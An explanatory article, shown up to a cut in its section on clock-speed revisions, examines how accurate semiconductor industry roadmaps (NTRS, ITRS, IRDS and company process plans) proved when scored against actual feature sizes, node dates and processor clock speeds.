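# How far ahead industry technology roadmaps can be trusted

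## What an industry roadmap states and how its accuracy is measured

An industry technology roadmap is a dated list of the technical values or products that an industry or company expects or aims to reach. A typical entry pairs a quantity with a year, such as the width of the lines on a memory chip in 2007. *Technology roadmapping*, a peer-reviewed history of the subject, credits Motorola, BP and Philips, among others, with the modern form, which shows markets, products and technologies as parallel layers along a time axis. It traces earlier versions to NASA, Boeing and the US Air Force. Companies and governments use roadmaps for decisions that take years to pay off, such as which machine to develop or which research to fund, so they need to know how far ahead the dates are reliable.

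Semiconductor roadmaps are the best material for testing how far ahead a roadmap can be trusted, because the chip industry has issued them since 1992, they give figures for particular years, and many of those years have passed. The industry has an unusually strong reason to publish its expectations. A chip maker buys machines and materials from many specialised suppliers, and a new machine is of little use until the others for the same generation of chips are ready. A shared timetable gives each supplier a date to work towards.

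### From the NTRS to the IRDS

Spencer and Seidel give a first-hand account of how the series began in *International Technology Roadmaps*. SEMATECH, a consortium of US chip makers and the federal government, held its first planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. In April 1991, nearly 100 people met in North Carolina to discuss whether US firms could develop a 0.12-micron (120-nanometre) manufacturing process by 2000, earlier than forecast. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, then took over the work and put Gordon Moore, chairman of Intel, in charge of its technology committee. In November 1992, Moore chaired a workshop in Irving, Texas, where about 200 people from industry, universities and government set out what the industry would need for each of five successive chip generations, through 2007. The result was the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors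 (NTRS), which was followed by new editions in 1994 and 1997.

By then chip making had spread across several continents. In April 1998 the US association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, according to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), and the National roadmap became the International one, the ITRS. For the 2001 edition 839 experts volunteered. Just over half worked for chip makers, and most of the rest worked for equipment and materials suppliers, research institutes and universities. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, the committee rewrote the whole document in odd-numbered years until 2013 and published lighter updates in between. In 2016 the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, took on the series as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) and widened it to cover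 whole computing systems. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists editions still on a two-year cycle, with full editions in 2022 and 2024 and updates in 2023 and 2025.

The span has stayed at 15 years. The 1999 and 2001 editions of the ITRS split it into "near-term years", with a column for every year, and "long-term years", with a column for every third year. Two rows from the 2001 edition show the format.

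| Year of production | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch (nm) | 130 | 115 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Microprocessor physical gate length (nm) | 65 | 53 | 45 | 37 | 32 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

The ITRS's main measure of feature size was the half-pitch of DRAM, the working memory of a computer. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line on the chip to the next, and the ITRS used the DRAM value because DRAM had the most closely spaced lines of any product. A technology node is a manufacturing generation, which the ITRS tied to a half-pitch about 0.7 times that of the generation before. Because 0.7 squared is about one half, a circuit shrunk to 0.7 times its length and width takes up about half the area, and about twice as many transistors fit on the same chip.

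That doubling links the node to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The 2001 ITRS put the interval at 18 months, and the glossary in ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) put it at 18 to 24 months. Moore's law describes what an industry has achieved, and no physical principle guarantees it. According to the same glossary, some people regard it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

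Company announcements are a poor guide to half-pitch. In 2003 several logic manufacturers announced "90 nm" production although the metal lines on their chips had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm. The ITRS committee asked why and learned that the firms had averaged the half-pitch with the much shorter printed gate length. The gap between process names and half-pitch has widened since. Gargini, chairman of the IRDS, writes in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) that the processes then sold as 5 and 3 nm belonged to roughly a 12 nm node by the 1994 definition. Tom's Hardware reports that a roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec includes a "0.3 nm" generation by 2038, though imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to stop shrinking in 2030. Scoring old roadmaps against the names of commercial processes would therefore make the roadmaps look far too pessimistic.

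### Forecast, target or requirement

The 2001 edition describes the values in the table above as both predictions and targets. Its foreword refers to predicting the main trends, and a note under the tables calls the values best current estimates of when each technology will enter production. Elsewhere the edition calls them "targets", and the tables are titled "technology requirements". According to the introduction, contributors put the roadmap together "in the spirit of a challenge". They asked what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law, assuming that the cost of each function on a chip would keep falling by about 25% a year. Their answer describes the conditions for the trend to continue but leaves open whether anyone will meet them.

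The cost rows show how much a requirement can differ from a forecast. The 2003 ITRS lists an "affordable" cost per bit of memory for years up to 2018. Its contributors derived these figures from the historical trend in selling prices, less a normal profit margin, independently of the roadmap's own figures for chip size and density. The row therefore gives the cost that the market would need, whether or not engineers could deliver it.

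Some pressure towards optimism was deliberate. A central committee drew up the headline tables first, basing them partly on the business case for keeping up the historical pace. The 2001 ITRS describes this as a way to offset the working groups' tendency to be conservative. Companies then tried to beat the published dates, which is one reason a roadmap can change the outcome it describes.

The contributors also used colours to mark their doubts. A white cell meant that manufacturable solutions existed and were being optimised, a yellow cell that such solutions were known, and a red cell that none were known. A run of red cells across the tables became known as the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 the ITRS placed this wall at the 100 nm node and projected that the industry would reach it by 2005. In 2001, with the industry moving faster than planned, it brought the date forward to 2003 at the earliest.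 Most red areas began within five years, so red was not confined to the distant columns.

The 2001 ITRS concedes that red covered two different opinions. In some red cells, the contributors agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any solution then proposed. In others, they agreed that the industry would never reach it, because some workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would stop. A reader of the table could not tell the two apart. The roadmap also warns that some readers treated any number, whatever its colour, as on its way to certain implementation, and calls this "a serious mistake".

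This complicates any score. A supplier who ordered equipment for a date in the table relied on that date as a forecast, so it is reasonable to check how that supplier would have fared. The result measures how far suppliers could rely on the table, which is not quite the same as its contributors' foresight. Where the table's colours survive, a scorer can learn more by scoring red entries separately. If red entries came true as often as white ones, the contributors' doubts did not help predict which entries would come true.

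### Date error and value error

An entry's forecasting horizon is the time between when the forecast was made and the year it refers to. In the 2001 edition, the 65 nm entry for 2007 has a horizon of six years, and the 22 nm entry for 2016 has a horizon of fifteen years.

An entry's error can be expressed as a date error or a value error. The date error is the number of years by which the industry reached the forecast value early or late. The value error is the difference between the forecast and the value the industry had reached in the forecast year. Suppose a roadmap gives 100 nm for a certain year, the industry gets there two years early, and features keep shrinking by a factor of 0.7 every two years. Chips will be at 70 nm in the forecast year, so the date error is two years and the actual value is 30% below the forecast.

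Dividing the other way would make the forecast 43% too high. Analysts usually avoid this ambiguity by taking the logarithm of the ratio, so that a forecast of twice the true value and a forecast of half of it count as errors of equal size. In logarithms, the size of the value error equals the date error times the yearly rate of change. This is the actual rate between the two dates, which may differ from the rate in the roadmap. The 2003 ITRS gives a yearly reduction in feature size of 15.9% if a node takes two years and 10.9% if it takes three, so a one-year date error means a value error of about 16% in the first case and 11% in the second.

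The same date error can therefore be a large value error on a fast trend and a negligible one on a slow trend. The 1992 roadmap, whose tables Spencer and Seidel reprint, contains both fast and slow trends. The last column below gives the value error that a lead of exactly two years would produce if each quantity moved at its planned average pace.

| Quantity in the 1992 roadmap | 1992 | 2007 | Actual value if two years early |
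|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per DRAM chip | 16 million | 16 billion | 2.5 times the forecast |
| Smallest feature (microns) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 19% below the forecast |
| Wafer processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.50 | 2% below the forecast |

A percentage error can also be converted into years, and then the slow trend looks worse. A processing cost 5% above the forecast would be more than five years behind schedule. Calling a roadmap "accurate to within 5%" or "within two years" therefore means little unless the reader knows how fast the quantity was changing.

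Date error also cannot be calculated if the industry has not reached the forecast value by the time of scoring. The scorer can only record a minimum number of years by which the industry is late. Leaving these entries out would be badly misleading, because it would remove the worst failures from the average. Value error can still be calculated in these cases, because the quantity has some value in the forecast year.

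### What a fair test needs

Calculating a date error requires a fixed rule for when the industry has "reached" a value, because chip makers pass several milestones on the way to market, often years apart. Engineers showed a one-gigabit DRAM at a conference in 1997, while the ITRS dates for the same chip were 1999 for the first engineering samples and 2003 for volume production. The choice of milestone could therefore change the result by six years.

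Under the 2003 rule, a node was in production once one leading manufacturer shipped at least 10,000 units a month from production tooling and a second followed within three months. Most of this was already in the 2001 edition, but in 2003 the committee made it explicit that customers must first have qualified the product, meaning tested and accepted it. In 2001 the committee had dated the 250, 180 and 130 nm nodes to 1997, 1999 and 2001. With the explicit condition, data from DRAM manufacturers moved them to 1998, 2000 and 2002. The 1994 roadmap had forecast 180 nm for 2001, so the industry was two years early by the old dates and one year early by the new ones. By the new dates, even the 2001 roadmap was a year too early in listing 130 nm for 2001. A one-year error in feature size may therefore come from the definition of production as easily as from the forecast.

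A test also has to score each edition as it was published. Spencer and Seidel remark that roadmaps are out of date as soon as they are written, and the industry deals with this by revising them regularly. But a revision made in 2001 doesn't make an entry from 1994 more accurate. The 1999 ITRS forecast 130 nm for 2002, and the next full edition moved it to 2001. These are two forecasts with different horizons, so they have to be scored separately.

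Accuracy alone is weak evidence of skill, because a steady trend is easy to forecast. The roadmap should therefore be compared with a naive forecast that anyone could have made without 839 experts. For a quantity that grows or shrinks exponentially, the naive forecast should extend the recent rate, since a forecast of no change would be too easy to beat. In 1994 the comparison would have shown little, because the roadmap was close to the naive forecast. Spencer and Seidel report that the participants could not agree on how to model a slowdown, so they assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. The 2001 edition allows a more useful comparison. The industry had moved to a new node every two years since 1995, but the contributors expected a return to every three years. Moving from 130 nm in 2001 to 22 nm takes five nodes, so 22 nm would arrive in 2011 at the recent pace and in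 2016 according to the roadmap.

Finally, the test must cover all the entries. Gargini states that the industry achieved all the technical goals that the ITRS proposed in 1998. He lists several innovations that he says entered production on schedule, including high-k gate insulators, which reduce leakage current, in 2007, and FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin for a channel, in 2011. But Gargini chairs the successor body, and his examples are technologies that did arrive. By his dates, these two also came about two and four years later than the 2001 ITRS suggested. According to that edition, low-power chips might need high-k insulators by around 2005, and FinFETs or similar designs might enter manufacturing by about 2007.

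Even a full count can mislead, because the entries are not independent. Working groups tied many rows to one of a few "driver" rows, such as DRAM half-pitch. When the committee brought a driver forward by a year, the dependent rows moved with it by default, so a hundred correct entries may reflect one correct guess about half-pitch.

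## Chip feature sizes forecast since 1992 and what was built

The 1992 roadmap forecast a feature size for every third year up to 2007, and by 2004 the industry had passed all of them. The forecasts for 1995 and 1998 were accurate, but memory makers reached the later sizes ahead of schedule. Their lead grew from one year for the 2001 size to more than three years for the 2007 size.

### When each half-pitch went into production

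The best production dates are the ones DRAM manufacturers gave the ITRS in 2003 for qualified chips: 350 nm in 1995, 250 nm in 1998, 180 nm in 2000 and 130 nm in 2002. A survey the next year added 90 nm in 2004, according to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005).

Less evidence is available after 2004. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) lists "actual" DRAM half-pitches, but the values halve exactly every five years, from 180 nm in 2000 to 45 nm in 2010. Feature sizes in real factories do not shrink that evenly, so the values almost certainly come from a fitted curve. They put 90 nm in 2005, later than the survey does. The choice of manufacturer could explain the one-year difference. Samsung introduced its 90 nm process in mid-2004, whereas its competitor Elpida began production in April 2005 and planned volume production for that summer (*Elpida Begins Production of DDR2 SDRAM Using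 90 nm Process Technology*, 2005).

The scores below use the survey dates up to 2004, Allan's 45 nm for 2010 and the 2011 ITRS edition's 36 nm for 2011. Sizes between those points are calculated from a steady rate of shrinkage. This gives 80 nm for 2005 and 71 nm for 2006, which fits Samsung's 80 nm production in late 2005 and its plan to make 70 nm chips in late 2006. For years after 2011, the scores use the 2011 edition's short-range forecasts in place of measurements, and the table marks those scores with "about".

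The dates do not all refer to the same milestone. Spencer and Seidel explain that the 1992 table uses the start of production and their 1994 table uses the first DRAM shipment. Both milestones come before the qualified volume production used in the survey, so the scores, if anything, understate the industry's lead over these two roadmaps. By 2011 the definition had also loosened, with the committee counting from the first company's production and accepting that the second might follow more than three months later.

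### Forecast and actual half-pitch by horizon

Each cell gives the forecast, the date error and, in brackets, the forecast divided by the actual value in the forecast year. "Early" means the industry reached the forecast size before the roadmap's date. Date errors are rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Horizon | 1992 roadmap | 1999 ITRS | 2001 ITRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 350 nm in 1995: on time (1.0) | 130 nm in 2002: on time (1.0) | 90 nm in 2004: on time (1.0) |
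| 6 years | 250 nm in 1998: on time (1.0) | 100 nm in 2005: 1.5 years early (1.2) | 65 nm in 2007: on time (1.0) |
| 9 years | 180 nm in 2001: 1 year early (1.2) | 70 nm in 2008: 2 years early (1.2) | 45 nm in 2010: on time (1.0) |
| 12 years | 120 nm in 2004: 1.5 years early (1.3) | 50 nm in 2011: 2 years early (1.4) | 32 nm in 2013: about 1 year early (1.1) |
| 15 years | 100 nm in 2007: 3.5 years early (1.6) | 35 nm in 2014: about 3 years early (1.4) | 22 nm in 2016: about 0.5 years early (1.1) |

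The average date error is zero for forecasts three years ahead, half a year at six years, one year at nine, a year and a half at twelve and a little over two years at fifteen. On these dates, none of the fifteen entries was too optimistic, although Allan's curve would make the 2001 edition's 90 nm entry a year too early. The 1994 roadmap, which falls between the editions in the table, fits the same pattern. It forecast 130 nm for 2004 and 70 nm for 2010, and the industry reached the first two years early and the second almost four years early.

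Most of the error arose between 1998 and 2004. From 1995 to 1998 the industry took three years to advance one node, as the roadmaps assumed. It then advanced three nodes in six years, from 250 nm to 90 nm. It gained a year on the schedule with each node, so by 2004 it was three years ahead. The next two nodes, from 90 nm to 45 nm, also took six years, so the lead stopped growing.

A forecast's error therefore depended on how much of the fast period fell between the year it was written and the year it was for. Of the forecasts made in 1992, the one for 1998 spanned none of the fast period and the one for 2007 spanned all of it. Forecasting further ahead increased the risk of error because it left more time for the pace to change. Even a nine-year forecast could be exact if the pace held or two mistakes cancelled out.

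The 2001 edition correctly forecast 90 nm for 2004, but only because two errors cancelled out. It listed 130 nm for 2001, a year too early, and allowed three years for the step to 90 nm, which took two. The 1999 edition had correctly given 2002 for 130 nm, but the committee changed it to 2001 as the date approached.

The committee had been unsure of its schedule, and its 2000 ITRS update set out three scenarios for the step after 130 nm: 100 nm in 2005, 100 nm in 2004, or 90 nm in 2004, which it labelled the "best-case opportunity". The 2001 edition adopted this last scenario, the most aggressive, and DRAM makers matched it.

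Part of that apparent acceleration came from correcting rounded figures. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) shows that the committee replaced the targets of 100, 70, 50 and 35 nm with 90, 65, 45 and 32 nm. A full node reduces feature size to about seven tenths of the previous node's, so the node after 130 nm should have been about 91 nm, not 100. Between the 1999 and 2001 tables, the dates moved a year earlier and the target sizes also shrank by about a tenth.

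The 2001 contributors' DRAM forecast was more accurate than the naive one, which predicted a half-pitch of 22 nm for 2011, when the actual figure was 36 nm. The return to a three-year cycle came this time, though later than they expected. Kahng, who chaired one of the working groups, was wary of the prediction and added "so we have said before" to his slide about it.

The table's fifteen cells are weaker evidence than they appear. The roadmap's own committee gathered the production dates from companies that also helped set the targets. The exact match at nine years needs particular caution, because Allan's fitted curve ends at 45 nm in 2010, the same point that the 2001 edition forecast. His slides also cite Samsung's mass production of "40 nanometer class" DRAM, which is consistent with 45 nm but doesn't establish the exact half-pitch.

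The entries are also not independent of each other. The survey's date for 90 nm affects scores in all three columns, so a one-year error in that date would change many cells. The forecasts in all three editions were also tested against the same acceleration and slowdown. They can show how much a change of pace reduced accuracy, but data from one industry over about twenty years cannot show how often such changes occur.

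### Flash memory and gate length

The committee watched DRAM half-pitch more closely than any other number, and its forecasts for other dimensions in the same tables were less accurate. Ishiuchi (2006), who chaired Japan's roadmap committee, reprinted the main rows of the 2005 edition. The 2011 edition gives values for the same dimensions in 2011, so every row below tests a forecast made six years ahead.

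| Dimension | 2005 forecast for 2011 (nm) | Value in 2011 (nm) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory half-pitch | 36 | 22 | 1.6 |
| DRAM half-pitch | 40 | 36 | 1.1 |
| Microprocessor metal half-pitch | 40 | 38 | 1.1 |
| Microprocessor printed gate length | 27 | 35 | 0.8 |
| Microprocessor physical gate length | 16 | 24 | 0.7 |

Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, shrank far faster than forecast. The 2005 committee assumed that flash would settle into a three-year cycle, one year ahead of DRAM. Flash makers instead went from roughly 64 nm in 2006 to 22 nm in 2011, taking less than two years per node.

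The 2001 edition looks less accurate when judged by flash memory. The 2003 definition of a node used the smallest half-pitch in the industry, regardless of product, and by 2011 flash had the smallest. By that definition the industry was at 22 nm in 2011, five years before the roadmap's date and in the year given by the naive two-year extrapolation. Flash and DRAM half-pitches are not quite equivalent, because flash lines without contacts are easier to print. The 2005 committee estimated that this put flash about one year ahead. After subtracting that year, the roadmap was still four years too slow for flash, compared with half a year for DRAM.

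Forecasts of gate length were sometimes too long and sometimes too short. The gate switches a transistor on and off, and a shorter gate generally lets the transistor switch faster. The 1999 edition forecast microprocessor gate lengths of 100 nm in 2001 and 65 nm in 2005. It treated the printed gate and the finished gate as the same size, but manufacturers had learned to etch the gate narrower after printing it. The 2001 edition put the finished gate at 65 nm that year, four years earlier than the 1999 edition had forecast.

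The committee then assumed that the rapid shrinkage would continue until 2005 and slow down afterwards, but gate lengths shrank more slowly than it forecast. The 2001 edition gave a physical gate length of 25 nm for 2007 and 18 nm for 2010. Allan's later table gives 32 nm and 27 nm for those years, and the industry did not reach 25 nm until late 2010, more than three years behind schedule. STRJ (2008), the Japanese committee, surveyed companies in Japan and found that the 2007 edition ran about three years ahead of the real trend for high-performance chips. That edition's forecast for low-standby-power chips, which are used where a battery must last, nearly matched the survey.

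Some of this error was already in the starting value. The 2005 edition gave 32 nm as the gate length for 2005, but the later table dates that value to 2007. If the starting value is two years out, the error carries through to every later entry in the row.

Although manufacturers missed the gate-length targets, Allan's slides report that the speed and power gains behind those targets were still on track, because manufacturers had turned to new materials and transistor designs. The slides show physical gate length flat from 2008 to 2009. The timing of the substitutes was also hard to predict. FinFETs arrived in 2011, four years later than the 2001 edition had suggested but four years before the 2015 date that later contributors had set for such multi-gate transistors.

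### Node names without a matching dimension

By 2011 the ITRS had stopped using the term "technology node" in its own tables, partly because companies often claimed "node acceleration" in press releases without defining their criteria. Companies kept using node names, and the gap between a node's name and its half-pitch kept growing.

| Process name | Approximate metal half-pitch | Half-pitch divided by name |
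|---|---|---|
| "90 nm", 2003 | 110 to 120 nm | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| "22 nm", 2011 | 38 nm | 1.7 |
| "10 nm", described in 2014 | 24 nm | 2.4 |
| "5 nm" and "3 nm", early 2020s | 12 nm | 2.4 to 4 |

The "22 nm" row comes from Allan, and the "10 nm" row comes from *ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2015). The last row uses Gargini's estimate of roughly 12 nm for both the 5 nm and 3 nm processes, although the step between them would be more than one node under the old definition.

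His estimate also gives a rough check on the late ITRS. The 2011 edition forecast a metal half-pitch of 11.9 nm for microprocessors in 2020 and 9.5 nm in 2022. Production of "5 nm" chips began in 2020 and of "3 nm" chips in 2022. If the "5 nm" chips had already reached 12 nm, the forecast for 2020 was on time, and if only the "3 nm" chips had, it was about two years too early. In either case the forecast for 2022 was too fast, after two decades in which half-pitch forecasts had mostly been too slow. The same edition forecast 6.0 nm for 2026, half the half-pitch of the "3 nm" chips.

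Correcting a roadmap for its past bias works only while the bias lasts, and forecasters who expected the industry to keep beating its roadmap were wrong. Neisser and Wurm, who worked at the SEMATECH consortium, noted that the 2013 ITRS forecast a 10 nm half-pitch for logic chips in 2022 or 2023, starting with the fins of their transistors. Because the industry "typically exceeds the roadmap", they assumed a two-year cycle and suggested 2020. Gargini's figure of a 12 nm half-pitch in the early 2020s gives little support to the earlier date, although it describes metal lines rather than fins.

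The last ITRS edition, in 2015, and its successor, the IRDS, forecast less shrinkage in gate length than earlier editions had. The 2005 ITRS had forecast 6 nm for 2020, while the 2015 edition forecast that gate length would reach 10 nm in 2021 and stay there. By 2022, the IRDS put it at about 16 nm for that year and forecast that it would stop shrinking at 12 nm from 2028. Node names, however, advanced faster than forecast. The 2017 IRDS placed the "3 nm" generation in 2024, but later editions moved it to 2022, the year Samsung and TSMC started production. The IRDS therefore looks too slow when judged by node names, although the ITRS forecasts look too fast when judged by gate length. The longest IRDS forecasts, for the 2030s, cannot yet be checked.

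### Process roadmaps from Intel, TSMC and Samsung

Chip makers also publish their own roadmaps, usually for two to five years ahead. These are promises about the company's factories, so the company controls much of the outcome. The roadmaps give dates for named processes, so scoring them measures whether a product with that process name arrived on time.

In 2015, Neisser and Wurm reported that the industry planned to start "10 nm" logic production in 2016 and expected "7 nm" to follow in 2018. Samsung announced 10 nm production in October 2016, and TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018. Intel, however, had planned its own 10 nm process for about 2016, postponed it to 2017 and did not ship chips in large volume until 2019. This three-year error, on a forecast made only one or two years ahead, was larger than the average error of DRAM half-pitch forecasts made fifteen years ahead.

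Intel attributed the delay to trying to increase transistor density by about 2.7 times in one step without EUV lithography, the shorter-wavelength printing method that its competitors later adopted. The resulting process was about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm. By that measure, Intel was about a year behind TSMC, though three years behind its own schedule. Intel's product planners had to cope with the full three-year delay, even though an outside customer comparing suppliers would care about the gap with TSMC.

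In July 2021, Intel promised "five nodes in four years": Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, Intel 20A and Intel 18A, all by 2025. Intel 7 was already close to shipping. Intel 4 and Intel 3 reached products in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the company dropped 20A from its main planned product and shifted its engineers to 18A. The 2021 plan scheduled 18A for early 2025, and Intel later moved the date up to the second half of 2024. Volume production began in late 2025, within a year of the original date but about a year after the revised one. The revision made the forecast less accurate, as it had with DRAM makers and 130 nm.

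TSMC has kept closer to its dates. It planned 3 nm production for the second half of 2022 and held the opening ceremony on 29 December. It planned 2 nm production for 2025 and started volume production in the fourth quarter. Samsung aimed to begin 3 nm production in 2021 and began in June 2022, but it started 2 nm production in 2025 as planned. Both companies set these dates three or four years ahead and started production within about a year of them.

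However, the companies announce their own production start dates, and "production" can mean anything from a few wafers to a full factory. They also name their own processes, so a company in difficulty can keep its date by offering a smaller improvement under the next name. TSMC said its 2 nm process raised chip density by about 15% over its improved 3 nm process, whereas a new node in the 1994 sense roughly doubled density.

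## Clock speed, EUV lithography and 450 mm wafers

The ITRS tables that forecast half-pitch so well were badly wrong about processor clock speed. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second, usually given in gigahertz (GHz, billions per second). The 2001 edition forecast 28.8 GHz for 2016, but by the end of that year no company had sold a processor faster than 5.5 GHz.

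The committee calculated these speeds from how much it expected transistors to shrink. Gate lengths fell about three years behind schedule, but at the planned rate of growth, that delay accounts for less than a factor of two in speed. The larger mistake was in the committee's assumptions about what smaller transistors could do.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its supply voltage by the same factor. From one technology node to the next, that factor is about 0.7. The transistor's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 0.7 of its old value. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.

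The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. The lower capacitance cancels the higher frequency, so power falls with the square of the voltage, to about half. A chip at the new node has twice as many transistors, but each uses half the power, so the chip runs 1.4 times as fast without giving off more heat.

All of this depends on the voltage. The table applies the same formula to one node when the voltage falls by less than the dimensions do.

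| Change over one node | Voltage × 0.7 | Voltage × 0.85 | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Switching power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of chip area | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 |

By 2002 the industry was planning for the middle column. Kahng, who chaired the ITRS design group, put voltage scaling at 0.85 per node and warned that power was "running out" as a way to gain speed.

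Leakage kept the supply voltage from falling further. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt increases the leak roughly tenfold. In 1974 the leak was so small that it could grow for decades before it mattered, although Dennard's paper already noted that this part of a transistor's behaviour would not scale with the rest.

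By 2001 little of that margin remained. In the device figures in Kahng's slides, the threshold voltage of high-performance transistors falls from 0.19 V in 2001 to 0.05 V in 2007 and almost to zero by 2013. The allowed leakage rises a hundredfold by 2007 and a thousandfold by 2016. These values are for room temperature, and a chip at working temperature would leak 15 to 40 times more. Thinner gate insulators added a second source of leakage, because electrons tunnel through a layer only a few atoms thick.

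Differences between individual transistors made the problem worse. In a talk on processor design, Naffziger (2006) showed that top speed varied by about 25% and leakage by more than threefold. The slowest transistors on a chip limit its speed, while the smallest ones cause most of its leakage. A manufacturer can speed up a slow chip by raising its voltage, but its power use then rises with the square of the voltage.

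Engineers stopped lowering the threshold voltage, and the supply voltage of fast processors settled at around 1 V. If clock speeds kept rising at the same rate, each new node would now produce more heat per square centimetre. Computer makers had already reached the limit of what they could afford to cool, which was about 120 W for processors of the time, according to the 2007 ITRS. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4.

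From 2005, PC makers sold chips with several cores, each a complete processor. Two cores running at 80% of the voltage and 80% of the frequency use about as much power as one core at full speed, since 2 × 0.8³ is 1.02. Together they can do up to 1.6 times the work if the software can divide it between them. Kahng had already recommended more cores at lower frequency and voltage to save power in his 2002 slides, so the design group foresaw the industry's response while the clock table still showed chips getting faster.

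### Clock speeds forecast and sold

The performance tables in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) start at 1.7 GHz for 2001, although Intel was selling a 2 GHz Pentium 4 by that August. The 1999 edition's forecast for 2001 was closer, at 2.1 GHz, a speed that Design & Reuse (2001) reported processor makers were then reaching.

Each cell below gives the forecast, then the highest clock speed of any processor sold by that year, and in brackets the forecast divided by the actual speed.

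| Horizon | 2001 ITRS | 2003 ITRS | 2007 ITRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2004: 4.0 GHz, actual 3.8 (1.1) | 2006: 6.8 GHz, actual 3.8 (1.8) | 2010: 5.9 GHz, actual 5.2 (1.1) |
| 6 years | 2007: 6.7 GHz, actual 4.7 (1.4) | 2009: 12.4 GHz, actual 5.0 (2.5) | 2013: 7.3 GHz, actual 5.5 (1.3) |
| 9 years | 2010: 11.5 GHz, actual 5.2 (2.2) | 2012: 20.1 GHz, actual 5.5 (3.6) | 2016: 9.2 GHz, actual 5.5 (1.7) |
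| 12 years | 2013: 19.3 GHz, actual 5.5 (3.5) | 2015: 33.4 GHz, actual 5.5 (6.1) | 2019: 11.5 GHz, actual 5.5 (2.1) |
| 15 years | 2016: 28.8 GHz, actual 5.5 (5.2) | 2018: 53.2 GHz, actual 5.5 (9.7) | 2022: 14.3 GHz, actual 5.8 (2.5) |

The actual speeds are those of Intel's Pentium 4 up to 2006, IBM's server and mainframe processors from 2007 to 2019, and an Intel desktop chip in 2022. This choice favours the roadmap, because few people bought IBM mainframes, and the 2022 chip reached 5.8 GHz only in short bursts. Intel's fastest desktop processors in 2016 peaked at 4.4 GHz, which would make the 2001 forecast 6.5 times too high instead of 5.2.

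All fifteen forecasts were too high, and in each edition the error grew with the horizon. The 2001 edition was within about 5% at three years, but only because processors kept getting faster until late 2004. Its forecast for 2005 was 36% too high. Once the trend had stopped, even short-range forecasts could be far off. The 2003 edition's three-year forecast, for 2006, was 78% too high.

The date errors are larger still. Processors did not reach 5.6 GHz, the forecast for 2006, until 2022, sixteen years late. By 2024 they had still not reached 6.7 GHz, the forecast for 2007. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year peaked at 6.2 GHz. The same edition's worst date error for half-pitch was about one year.

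The faster trend in clock speed explains only part of the error. The 2001 edition projected that clock speeds would rise 17-fold in fifteen years, but they rose less than threefold from the Pentium 4 of 2001. Half-pitch shrank about sixfold over the same period, as projected.

The roadmap was still much more accurate than a forecast that simply extended the past trend. Clock speeds had been doubling every two years, and continuing at that pace from 2 GHz in 2001 would have given 16 GHz in 2007 and about 360 GHz in 2016. Kahng explained why the design group had expected a slowdown. Each node had doubled the clock speed, but smaller transistors supplied only a factor of 1.4. The other factor of 1.4 came from designers, who divided the processor's work into shorter steps so that each signal passed through fewer logic gates between ticks of the clock. This could not continue, because every extra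 step adds its own delay and circuits cannot generate clock pulses shorter than a certain length. The group therefore projected only the gain from smaller transistors.

Kahng plotted the 2001 figures next to a more cautious scenario from the 2000 update. That scenario assumed no innovation beyond shorter gates and had processors reaching 4.8 GHz at the 22 nm node in 2014. The fastest chip on sale that year ran at 5.5 GHz, so the scenario was only 13% too low after fourteen years. But it was close for the wrong reasons, since it also gave 1.2 GHz for 2003, when Intel was selling 3.2 GHz chips. Someone choosing between the two forecasts in 2003 would have rejected the one that was closer for 2014.

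The clock speed forecast was probably too high because the supply voltage forecast was too low. The 2001 edition forecast that high-performance chips would run at 0.4 V by 2016. At 1 V, a chip uses about six times as much switching power at any given frequency, so with the same power budget it would have to run at about a sixth of the speed. Actual speeds fell short by a factor of five. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because leakage and the number of active transistors also matter, but the voltage error is large enough to explain the clock speed error.

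### Revisions to the clock forecasts

The first major revision made the forecasts worse. In 2003 the ITRS raised its clock speed forecast for 2007 from 6.7 to 9.3 GHz and its forecast for 2016 from 28.8 to 39.7 GHz. Its model now fixed the clock cycle at 12 inverter delays (an inverter is the simplest logic gate), so that clock speed would rise in step with transistor speed. The same view was common outside the committee. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years, along with difficulties in distributing the clock signal at that speed.

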